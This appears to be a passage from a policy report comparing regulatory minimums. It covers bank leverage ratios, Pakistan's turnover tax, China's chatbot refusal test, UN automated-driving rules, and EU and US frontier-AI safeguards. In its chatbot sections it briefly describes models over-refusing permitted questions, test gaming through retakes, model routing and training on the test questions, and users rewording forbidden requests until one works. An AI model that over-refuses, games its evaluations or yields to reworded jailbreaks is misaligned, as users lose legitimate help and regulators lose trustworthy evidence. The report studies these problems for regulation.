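Supervision did not prevent any of this. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined each model before approving it. The approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers from safe to risky, so an examiner who checked only the ranking would have judged them favorably. But they were worse at estimating how risky the borrowers were overall, which determines the capital requirement.

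The banks' estimates were too low in every year of the study, including the recovery from the financial crisis. Models built on past data can be expected to miss a downturn, but that would not explain the low estimates during the recovery. The study covers years before the leverage ratio was due to become binding, so the German data show the misreporting that worried Blum but not whether a floor would have stopped it.

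### More risk and more capital

A floor can also encourage banks to take risks. The bond holder in the table needs capital of 30 under the leverage ratio and only 25.5 under the primary, risk-based rule. It could replace 50 of its bonds with company loans, which earn more, and its requirement would still be 30. This incentive ends once the bank has replaced about 53, because the risk-based requirement then reaches 30 and any further risk requires more capital.

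Acosta Smith and colleagues looked for this response among 655 banks in the European Union between 2005 and 2014. They compared banks with leverage ratios below 3% with banks above it, before and after the Basel Committee proposed a minimum leverage ratio at the end of 2009. Before 2010, the two groups did not differ significantly in how their risk was changing. Afterwards, banks below 3% raised their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. The average share in the sample was about 50%. The estimated increase was larger for banks further below the minimum, at 3.4 points for a bank with a leverage ratio of 1.5% and 1.1 points for one at 2.5%.

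The same banks strengthened their capital. Their leverage ratios rose by about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, which is a lot for a bank that starts below 3%. The share of banks below the minimum ratio fell from 17% in 2009 to 7% in 2014, although the minimum was not yet compulsory.

To compare the two effects, Acosta Smith and colleagues related both measures to 252 cases of distress, such as defaults, state rescues and forced mergers. In their basic models, one extra percentage point on the leverage ratio is associated with about 35–40% lower odds of distress. (The paper gives 43–51%, but that range comes from treating the model's coefficients as percentages.) An extra point of risk-weighted assets is associated with only about 1–3.5% higher odds. They then simulated raising the leverage ratio of every bank below the 3% minimum to that level while making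 its assets riskier.

| Assumed rise in risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets | Average fall in the probability of distress |
| --- | --- |
| 2 percentage points (about the observed response) | 86% |
| 6 percentage points | 69% |
| As much as possible before the risk-based rule takes over | 48% |

The last figure is only weakly significant. The whole simulation also assumes that capital itself accounts for the lower rate of distress. A bank with very little capital may have other weaknesses that more capital would not fix, so 86% is probably too optimistic as a forecast.

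Its measure of risk is a bigger problem, because it relies on risk-weighted assets, the figure that large German banks understated. If banks under the floor took extra risks that their models missed, those risks would not appear in the data. Measured risk could also rise without any change in a bank's assets, because a bank that must meet the leverage ratio saves nothing by reporting very low risk weights and so might report more honestly. Acosta Smith and colleagues rule out both possibilities by assuming that banks measure and report their risk accurately.

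The side effect seems to have been smaller in the United Kingdom. Finadium's *Bank of England working paper*, a summary of research published in 2023, reports that UK banks subject to the leverage ratio did not increase the risk of their assets compared with other banks, and slightly reduced their borrowing. The price of insuring their debt against default also fell relative to that of other banks. That price comes from investors rather than the banks' own models, so its fall is some independent evidence that the floor made the banks safer.

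### When the backstop becomes the main rule

A leverage ratio requires as much capital for a safe asset as for a risky one, which makes safe, low-profit business expensive. Suppose a 4% floor determines how much capital a bank must hold, and each unit of capital costs 0.1 a year. Holding another 100 of government bonds to trade with clients requires 4 more units of capital, which cost 0.4 a year. If the trading earns 0.3, the bank will not buy the bonds. Under the risk-based rule alone, the bonds would have required no capital and the bank would have bought them.

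Banks can also game the floor by reducing their exposure on the day it is measured. Suppose a bank has capital of 30 and an exposure of 1,050, a ratio of about 2.9%. If the regulator looks only at the last day of the quarter, the bank can let 50 of overnight loans lapse that day, report exactly 3% and lend the money again the next morning. The bank is no safer during the rest of the quarter, and its borrowers have to find other funding for a night. A regulator can remove most of the benefit by requiring banks to report an average of daily figures.

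The largest American banks face a higher version of the floor, called the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio. In November 2025, the three federal banking regulators weakened it to reduce what the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) describes as disincentives to lower-risk activities, such as trading in Treasuries (US government bonds). The OCC, one of the three regulators, explains in the text of the rule that the ratio should be a backstop to the risk-based requirements and not a "frequently binding constraint".

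The largest banking groups now need 3% plus half of their surcharge, an extra requirement for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. A group with a 2% surcharge therefore needs 4%. Chapman's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Final Rule* (2025) explains that for the groups' subsidiary banks, the addition to the standard 3% cannot exceed one percentage point. Banks could adopt the change from 1 January 2026.

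The Federal Reserve's board approved the rule by five votes to two. According to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*, the rule cuts required capital by less than 2% for the largest banking groups but by 28% for some of their subsidiaries. The cut for the groups is smaller because risk-based rules still apply to the whole group and require nearly as much capital as the old floor did.

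The banks welcomed the change. Greg Baer, president of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, argues in FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* that the change will help banks trade Treasuries in times of stress and leave the banks "exceedingly well capitalized".

A backstop that usually determines the result has become the main rule, which gives the regulators' argument its appeal. But how often a floor binds doesn't show whether the floor is too high or the primary measure has become too low. If banks' models understate risk, or if the official weights are too generous to some assets, the risk-based requirement falls and the leverage ratio becomes the binding requirement, as a backstop should.

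The critics reply partly by pointing to such errors. Under the American risk weights, a bank needs no more capital for a 30-year Treasury bond than for a short-term Treasury bill, although the bond's price falls much further when interest rates rise. Money and Banking's *US regulator should raise not lower big bank capital requirements* warns that a lower leverage ratio could lead many large banks to buy long-term bonds at once, exposing them all to the same interest-rate risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 largely because of this kind of risk. The leverage ratio also treats the bond and the bill alike, but it does require some capital for both.

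Money and Banking also objects to tying the floor to the surcharge. A floor protects against misjudged risk because it ignores estimates of risk, but the surcharge is based on risk. This objection applies only to the part of the floor above 3%, since the 3% is still the same for everyone. Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and Corey Klemmer, a former policy director at the Securities and Exchange Commission, are harsher. In *The Federal Reserve's other problem*, they call the proposal "shoddily prepared" and think it risks a financial crisis.

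On 1 October 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Supporters and critics of the change had both expected this. It supports the claim that the old floor had discouraged safe business, but whether the change was wise depends on the kind of bonds the banks are buying and on what happens if interest rates rise.

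American regulators have also proposed changing the primary measure. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes a March 2026 package that would move large banks away from their own models towards a more standardised method. If banks have less freedom to understate their risk, a lower floor is easier to defend. But the proposals would also reduce capital requirements. Together with the leverage change and planned changes to stress tests, they would lower the core capital the largest banks need by about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

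American community banks can choose to replace the precise risk-based calculation with a cruder measure, a high leverage ratio. Regulators lowered this ratio from 9% to 8%, effective July 2026 (FDIC, Federal Reserve and OCC, *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio*, 2026). The new ratio is about twice what a large bank's subsidiary needs when the leverage ratio is only a backstop. In Shavell's model of liability and regulation, a standard is likewise stricter when it is used alone than when it is combined with another instrument.

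### A minimum tax in Pakistan

Tax offices have a similar problem to bank supervisors, because a company calculates its own profit and can reduce its tax by exaggerating its costs. Turnover, the total value of a company's sales, is harder to falsify. Many developing countries therefore make companies pay either a tax on profits or a tax on turnover at a much lower rate, whichever is larger. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) estimates how much evasion such a minimum prevents, using the tax records of corporations in Pakistan.

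Suppose, hypothetically, that the profit tax is 30% and the turnover tax is 0.6%. A company with sales of 100 million rupees and a true profit of 5 million should pay 1.5 million. Each million rupees of fake costs saves it 300,000 until its reported profit falls to 2 million. At that point both taxes come to 600,000, and more fake costs save nothing. The company could still hide sales, but each million rupees hidden would save only 6,000.

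The incentive to exaggerate costs therefore disappears when reported profit falls to 2% of sales. Companies that would otherwise have reported 1.7% or 1.8% stop at 2%, so an unusually large number report that figure. Such bunching also occurs at a safety minimum, but here it is a sign that companies have stopped exaggerating their costs.

The size of the pile at 2% shows how much reporting has changed. Suppose that each band of 0.1 percentage points contains about 100 companies, except the band at 2%, which contains 400. The 300 extra companies would fill three bands, so without the minimum they would have been spread between about 1.7% and 2%. The company that moved furthest now reports profits higher by 0.3% of its sales. This calculation assumes that, without a minimum tax, the number of companies would change smoothly from band to band.

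Companies could also reach 2%, the point where one tax replaces the other, by changing how much they produce. But a 0.6% tax on sales gives them little reason to change production, whereas the benefit from exaggerating costs drops from 30% to nothing. If there is large bunching at 2%, most of it must therefore come from reporting. The 2013 version of the Pakistani study did find large bunching there.

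Best and colleagues estimate that turnover taxes reduce evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. These percentages are shares of corporate income, not of the amount previously evaded.

A turnover tax interferes with production. Suppose a cotton grower sells to a spinner for 100, the spinner sells yarn to a weaver for 150, and the weaver sells cloth for 200. A turnover tax of 0.6% on each sale takes 2.7 in total. If one company did all three jobs, it would pay 1.2. Companies therefore have a reason to merge even when separate firms would do the work better. A profit tax avoids this because each firm deducts what it pays its suppliers.

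Honest companies with thin margins also owe more under the turnover tax. A supermarket with sales of 100 million rupees and a true profit of 1 million would owe 300,000 under the profit tax but 600,000 under the turnover tax. The tax office can't distinguish it from a more profitable company that has invented costs. Similarly, a minimum safety standard imposes a safeguard on sound AI systems that don't need it.

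A government that could see every company's true profit would not need the turnover tax. When a government can't see true profits, the extra revenue from the tax may be worth more than the lost production, an example of the theory of the second best. A policy brief from the International Growth Centre (IGC) reaches this conclusion for developing countries, but calls such taxes "third-best".

### From banks and taxes to AI

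The German evidence is probably the most relevant to AI. A developer that evaluates its own model, much like a bank that estimates its own borrowers' risk, knows more than the supervisor and saves money if the estimate is low. The banks' estimates shifted in their favour after supervisors had approved their risk models, apparently without anyone falsifying a number. Evaluators at an AI company might similarly settle for weak elicitation because nobody there gains from a more alarming result.

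Blum's argument applies only partly to AI developers. If full safeguards cost a developer 10 and the floor costs 2, understating a dangerous model's risk saves 8 instead of 10, so the floor slightly reduces the incentive to do so. But a bank's capital is also money that the supervisor can take as a penalty, whereas a fine can't recover money that a developer has already spent on secure storage.

A floor for AI could also encourage developers to take more risk, as the leverage ratio did with banks. If every model needs the same safeguards, a developer can make a model more capable without spending more on safety. The leverage ratio added only limited risk because the risk-based rule stayed in force beside it. A regulator that adds a floor for AI would likewise need to keep the stricter duties that begin at a capability threshold.

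Bunching could in principle expose gaming by AI developers. If many models scored just below the level at which stricter duties begin, a regulator would have good reason to suspect gaming. But the regulator would need data from many firms to establish what the distribution looks like without gaming, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

Economists could easily measure the banks' errors by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. They had data on tens of thousands of loans, and two or three of every hundred borrowers defaulted each year. Nobody can make the same comparison for catastrophic misuse of AI, so a regulator would have to set the floor without knowing whether developers understate the danger by a tenth or by nine-tenths.

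The leverage ratio also has the advantage that a regulator doesn't need to know what will go wrong, because a bank's capital absorbs losses whether they come from bad mortgages, fraud or a rise in interest rates. This is hard to copy in AI, where each safeguard deals with a narrower range of harms.

Capital and turnover are fairly easy to count, although banks find ways to look smaller on the last day of a quarter. AI safety has no agreed measure, even a crude one. A regulator can count the computation used to train a model, the model's refusals or the employees with access to its weights, but none of these shows how safe the system is overall.

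## AI rules in force: measured minimums for chatbots and automated driving

Regulators have set measured minimums for two kinds of AI system. China expects a public chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. A United Nations regulation requires a car that is driving itself at 60 km/h to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. This distance is closely tied to whether the car can avoid a crash, whereas the refusal rate is a much weaker guide to the harm a chatbot might do.

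### China's test for chatbots

China's numbers first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, turned most of it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Some companies that have to meet the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

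Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve concern commercial violations or other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The developer compiles three banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each and counts the results.

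| What the test counts | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

Under the 2025 standard, the developer must reach the 90% mark twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software judging them. The developer must also add to or revise all three banks at least once a month.

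Without the last row, a developer could pass by making the chatbot refuse everything. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a chatbot that refused every question would score 100% on the first two tests. But it would fail the test in the last row, because it would refuse all 300 permitted questions and the limit is 15.

The cap also defeats crude keyword filters, because the permitted questions must cover subjects close to the forbidden ones. The bank must have at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, its ethnic groups, its history, gender and health. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "ethnic" would stop forbidden questions about ethnic hatred, but also harmless ones about ethnic customs.

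But the cap applies only to subjects in the bank. A developer doesn't have to include permitted questions about chemistry or computer security, so a chatbot could refuse all of those and stay below 5%. The developer can also choose easy permitted questions. A company might also pass by routing requests at random between a model that refuses too little and one that refuses too much, as Singh and colleagues showed for pairs of minimums.

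### The developer sets and marks the test

A developer must file its service with the regulator and include the test results. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, TC260-003 is the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, China's rules for generative AI services. TC260-003 allows the developer to carry out the assessment itself or hire another company. At least three senior people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The legal representative may also sign in one of the other two roles.

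The document also applies to specialists that build services on another company's foundation model. They must use a model already on file with the regulator and then assess their own services too, which resembles the minimum standards for both firms in the economic models.

A catalogue entry for the national standard, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as recommended rather than compulsory. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the 95% and 5% marks are now in an annex "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a chatbot refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Since the standard supports the filing process, a developer that wants a smooth filing still has good reason to reach all three marks.

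The 2025 standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is ordinary safety work, but the standard doesn't say that the training questions must differ from those in the final assessment, so a developer could train a model to pass the assessment without making it safer on other questions. Revising the questions monthly helps if the new ones are really different, but the developer writes those too.

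The Chinese scores therefore serve more as the primary test than as a backstop, because they are the main evidence that a chatbot is safe enough and no more precise evaluation comes before them. The regulator's review of the filing starts from a report based on those scores, so it is hard to treat the review as the primary test and the scores as a floor beneath it. The standard is also a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so any tests of their own are likely to use the same list of risks and miss the same dangers.

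The backstops in the two documents are other requirements, which apply however well the chatbot scores. Developers must screen what users type, employ people to monitor the service, accept complaints and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material.

Suspending users can offset some of the failures the test allows. Suppose a user keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each version has a 5% chance of getting an answer. With unlimited attempts, he will more likely than not have succeeded by the fourteenth. With only three, his chance is about 14%. TC260's document required measures such as suspension after three forbidden entries in a row or five in a day. The user could still open another account, and the safeguard does nothing if the filter doesn't recognise his request as forbidden. The 2025 standard instead leaves the developer to set the number of entries.

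### Passing on the fifth attempt

With a sample of 300 questions, a chatbot passes the refusal test if it answers no more than 15 of them. One that would refuse 93% of all such questions answers 21 on average and should fail. But the number varies from sample to sample, and the chance of 15 or fewer is

P(pass) = Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.07^*k* × 0.93^(300−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 15

which is about 10.3%. If the developer makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.897⁵, or about 42%.

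| Share of forbidden questions the chatbot would refuse | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 57% | 98% |
| 93% | 10% | 42% |
| 91% | 0.7% | 3% |

A chatbot that exactly meets the minimum fails the test more than four times in ten, so retakes protect sound systems against bad luck. They do this by making the test easier for every system to pass, much as a lower pass mark would.

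A regulator who sees only a chatbot's passing attempt will overrate the chatbot. Suppose half of the chatbots that developers test would refuse 97% of forbidden questions and the other half would refuse 93%. If each gets one attempt, about 9% of those that pass come from the weaker half, compared with about 29% if each gets up to five. TC260's document sets no limit on attempts before the developer submits its report. A team could cause this problem without acting dishonestly, by testing five slightly different versions of a model, none of them really better than the others, and releasing the one that passed.

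These figures assume that the questions come from a very large pool. With a bank of exactly 500, a lucky pass is less likely because the test's 300 questions are more than half of the bank. If the chatbot would refuse 465 of the 500 and always gives the same response to the same question, it has a 2.6% chance of passing in one attempt and about a 12% chance of passing at least once in five. A bank that small is also easier to train on, so the developer could prepare the chatbot to pass without relying on luck.

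A sample of 1,000 questions with the same 95% pass mark would cut the weaker chatbot's chance of passing at least once in five attempts to about 3%. The regulator could also require developers to report every attempt.

### What an average can hide

All three pass marks are also averages over many kinds of question, so a chatbot can fail every question of one kind and still pass, no matter how large the sample is.

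Suppose a chatbot always helps promote terrorism but otherwise behaves perfectly. The smallest permitted bank of forbidden questions has 500 questions, with as few as 20 in each category. The chatbot would refuse the other 480, or 96%, and would pass about 95% of the time on a random sample of 300. In the main bank, the category may have as few as 50 of the 2,000 questions, so the chatbot would give acceptable answers to 97.5%, far above the required 90%. Even if it also failed completely on two more categories of that size, it would still give acceptable answers to 92.5% of the main bank.

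A regulator could close this gap by setting a pass mark for each category. But a sample of 300 forbidden questions contains only about 12 from a category with 20 questions in the bank, too few to distinguish a refusal rate of 93% from one of 97%. Separate pass marks would need a much larger bank and would also give a company more opportunities to mix models.

The most severe dangers are not among the 31 risks in either document. TC260 tells developers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But a developer can meet the requirements for the question banks without including questions about any of these. Some questions about weapons might count as promotion of terrorism or as a danger to someone's health, but the developer could fill those categories with milder questions.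 A chatbot's score is therefore better evidence about political content and discrimination than about catastrophic misuse.

The numbers also matter only if the authorities enforce the standard. In its preface to the 2025 standard, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published English translations of both documents, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

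High scores in the filings would not show that the standard has changed how chatbots behave, because developers choose the questions. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same model new questions before and after its developer prepared it for filing. Some would need to be permitted questions on subjects outside the 13, because a developer under pressure to block forbidden requests could make its model overcautious on those subjects without affecting its score.

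### A minimum distance for automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car while it stays in its lane. MarkLines, a car-industry information service, reproduces part of the text. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version also limited the system to 60 km/h. The regulation combines technical requirements, an audit, reporting duties and tests.

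One of the technical requirements is a minimum distance from the vehicle in front, which Lexploria, a legal database, gives as

minimum distance = speed × minimum time gap

| Speed | Minimum time gap | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 seconds | 3.1 metres |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 seconds | 10.8 metres |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 seconds | 26.7 metres |

This minimum directly affects safety. Two cars that travel at the same speed and brake equally hard need the same distance to stop, so the gap between them only has to cover the distance the second car travels before it starts to brake. With a gap of 1.6 seconds, the second car avoids a collision if it starts to brake within 1.6 seconds of the first.

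The minimum distance also applies even if a manufacturer persuades the auditors that a shorter one is safe. Suppose it convinces them that its sensors are good enough for its cars to drive safely at 60 km/h with a gap of 20 metres. The cars still fail the requirement, because that is a time gap of 1.2 seconds.

Regulators can't set a number for every situation on the road, so where the specific rules don't apply, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex provides two simple computer models of this driver. Engineers can run a model through a scenario, such as another car cutting in, to see whether the driver could have prevented a crash. If so, the automated car should prevent it too.

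The driver models may be inaccurate. They predict either no reaction or full braking once a danger is apparent, but a good driver may ease off earlier, when the car in the next lane starts to drift. A model that reacts later than careful people do will classify some avoidable crashes as unavoidable. A car could then pass the benchmark and still be worse than a careful driver.

Each part of the regulation checks something the others can't. Auditors can examine how the manufacturer dealt with thousands of possible situations, most of which nobody will stage on a test track. The required manoeuvres show whether, in a few of those situations, a real car does what the documents claim. The European Union's separate rules for fully automated vehicles state that the systems are too complex for performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also supply documents demonstrating that there is no unreasonable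 risk.

A manufacturer that knows the test manoeuvres in advance can tune a car to them. It might make the car brake perfectly when a saloon cuts in from the left at a standard speed, but neglect a lorry that cuts in from the right. Volkswagen's diesel cars went further and could detect when they were being officially tested. The regulator can make tuning less useful by varying the speeds, vehicles and positions in the test.

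Tuning to the test is less of a concern with the following-distance rule than with the Chinese refusal test. A manufacturer that programs the formula into its cars has done what the regulator wanted, because keeping the distance is itself the safety measure. The rule also applies in ordinary traffic, where anyone with a camera can check it. A chatbot that has learned to refuse 500 particular questions may still answer the same requests in other words, and outsiders don't see most of its conversations.

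### A new regulation with fewer fixed tests

Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for rules for fully automated driving in general. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum approved identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one can sell in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement.

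The new UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries in the 1958 agreement on 30 July. It will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object, and it enters into force the same day, so it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the 1998 agreement, each country must still decide how to bring the rules into national law, as the American road-safety agency NHTSA explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

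Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. They must also record safety data and monitor performance on the road, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes the parallel rules under the 1998 agreement, adds that manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and submit a safety case.

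The balance has shifted away from measured minimums. In the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the leaders of the drafting group explains that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. The safety case becomes the primary test, with fewer numbers behind it. (At an earlier meeting of the UN working party that prepared the draft, China's representative said that her country's own regulation would build on it and add more detailed provisions.)

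The careful human driver remains the benchmark, but it is defined more loosely. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, without presuming that any one approach is better. The choice of approach could make a large difference. Suppose all drivers together have two crashes per million kilometres, while sober and attentive drivers have one. An automated car with 1.5 crashes over the same distance would look safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober and attentive one. The proposal does call for care in selecting and interpreting data about drivers, so an approval authority could reject a comparison with all drivers, but it would have to notice the problem and argue about it case by case. The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, with more changes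 expected for a September meeting (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, made a similar objection when NHTSA asked for comments. It supports the safety case and the monitoring duties, but thinks a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warns that the safety case could become a "documentation exercise". This risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in after they are on the road. Consumer Reports therefore wants independent experts to verify the safety case.

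Consumer Reports also proposes that manufacturers who submit a safety case should still have to meet existing and future vehicle safety standards, and that regulators should not accept a broad judgement of "overall safety" instead. In its 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would set a measured minimum, which the new rules rely on less. Popular support doesn't show that the test would prevent crashes, but a car that can't detect pedestrians is dangerous regardless of its safety case.

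Cost is harder to judge. NHTSA asked commenters for economic data and views on how the rules would affect innovation. The audits, the three kinds of testing and the years of monitoring will all be expensive, and a small manufacturer has fewer cars to spread the expense over. But manufacturers have also feared that a vehicle developed for one country would not be allowed in another. If one approval replaces separate procedures in dozens of countries, a demanding common rule could cost them less than many milder national ones.

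### Why driving is easier to measure than conversation

A regulator can restrict where an automated car operates, and Regulation 157 sets its numerical minimums only for roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. But people can ask a general chatbot about anything, in any wording, in a conversation of any length. Two thousand test questions are a tiny sample of what people might ask, and no one knows how well they represent the rest.

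People have driven cars for more than a century, so a regulator can also compare an automated car's crash rate with that of careful human drivers in similar conditions. It is much less clear what a competent and careful human would do in a chatbot's place. A good chemistry teacher answers many questions about explosives and refuses others, depending on who is asking and why, but a chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking.

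An automated car's performance in normal traffic is a reasonable guide to its future performance, because other road users seldom try to make it crash. Some chatbot users, however, look for requests the chatbot fails to refuse. If one of them finds a wording that works and publishes it, a failure rate of 5% in the test may rise to nearly 100% among people who copy it.

Crashes are also easier to detect than harm from chatbots. A crash leaves a damaged car and recorder data, and the police or an insurer usually hear about it. Regulators can compare the number of crashes with the distance driven if manufacturers report both. Consumer Reports asks for both figures because crash counts alone aren't enough to judge how safe a system is. When a chatbot helps someone commit a crime, the harm may occur months later and far away, with nothing to connect it to the conversation.

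Rare harms from driving are still difficult to measure. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million kilometres. To be 95% confident that its cars were no worse, a manufacturer would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars, each covering 80,000 kilometres a year, would take more than 37 years to drive that far. CTV News, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that about 8,000 robotaxis (driverless taxis) were operating in China and the United States at the end of 2025. At the same rate, they could together cover the distance in about six months. But they belong to different companies, and any major software update makes the earlier kilometres less informative.

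No regulator can therefore test a car's overall safety before release by counting deaths. This helps explain why the new regulation relies on safety cases before approval and monitoring afterwards. The measured minimums that work well in driving cover narrower things, such as the distance to the next car, where engineers already understand the link to crashes.

A chatbot with a narrow job could have minimums of that kind. If a pharmacy's chatbot only tells customers how to take their medicines, the regulator could require that it never state a dose above the maximum in an official list. Separate software could check every dose against the list before the customer sees it, in real use as well as in the test. A general chatbot can discuss doses too, but most of the other subjects it can discuss have no such list.

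## AI rules in force: required safeguards for frontier models

There is no official list of right answers for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so the rules for them rely on safeguards, plans and audits instead of scores. A rule can serve as a backstop if it requires some protection regardless of what the evaluation finds. The European Union, with qualifications, requires developers to keep their model weights secure whatever the evaluation finds. American state laws require developers to write and follow a safety plan, but let them decide how much protection it contains.

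### The European code

Under the AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, was due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means.

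Under the central rule of the code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This is a primary test, and the developer writes the criteria. The developer must define levels of risk in measurable terms, explain how it uses them and justify the result in a report to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't need the office's approval before release. It can submit the report on the day the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it sends a shorter version first.

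Under the code, signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full assessment. If earlier evaluators missed a danger in that older model, the new one may have the same danger and still be exempt from outside evaluation. A developer that later learns the reference was unsafe has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped.

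The security measures listed in an appendix come closest to a minimum standard. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and review who has access at least every six months. They must also run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, and check the backgrounds of staff who could gain access to the weights. An inspector can check each of these measures without knowing what the model can do.

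A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. Staging makes sense early in training, when there is little worth stealing, but it makes protection depend on evaluation again. If evaluators underestimate a half-trained model, the stronger protection may arrive late. Models less capable than one already free to download are exempt, and the duty ends when the developer publishes the model's weights.

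CSET describes the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". That fits the procedures, since every signatory has to assess, report on and secure its models. But the code sets no minimum level of safety for the finished model. A developer that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per year and another that accepts one in a million could both follow every step, unless the AI Office rejected the first developer's justification.

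### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its security for unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum for any of them.

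A law of this kind can still set a minimum standard indirectly. If a covered company's framework promises baseline security for every model it screens, as Microsoft's does, the company breaks the law by leaving any of those models without it, even one that did well in every evaluation. The state can enforce this minimum, but the company chooses it and can lower it. California requires only that a developer publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

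This arrangement gives cautious promises an advantage over ambitious ones. Suppose developer A promises that two senior employees will approve every access to its weights, while developer B promises only a password. If a single employee at A then opens the weights, A has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while B has complied with its own even though its weights are always easier to reach. A's lawyers will probably suggest a vaguer promise next year. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can compare them, but both developers may redact details to protect their security, and those details are where the frameworks differ most.

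New York's legislature came closer to imposing a minimum standard in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required "appropriate safeguards" against that risk, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither provision. It closely follows California's law, although it requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail".

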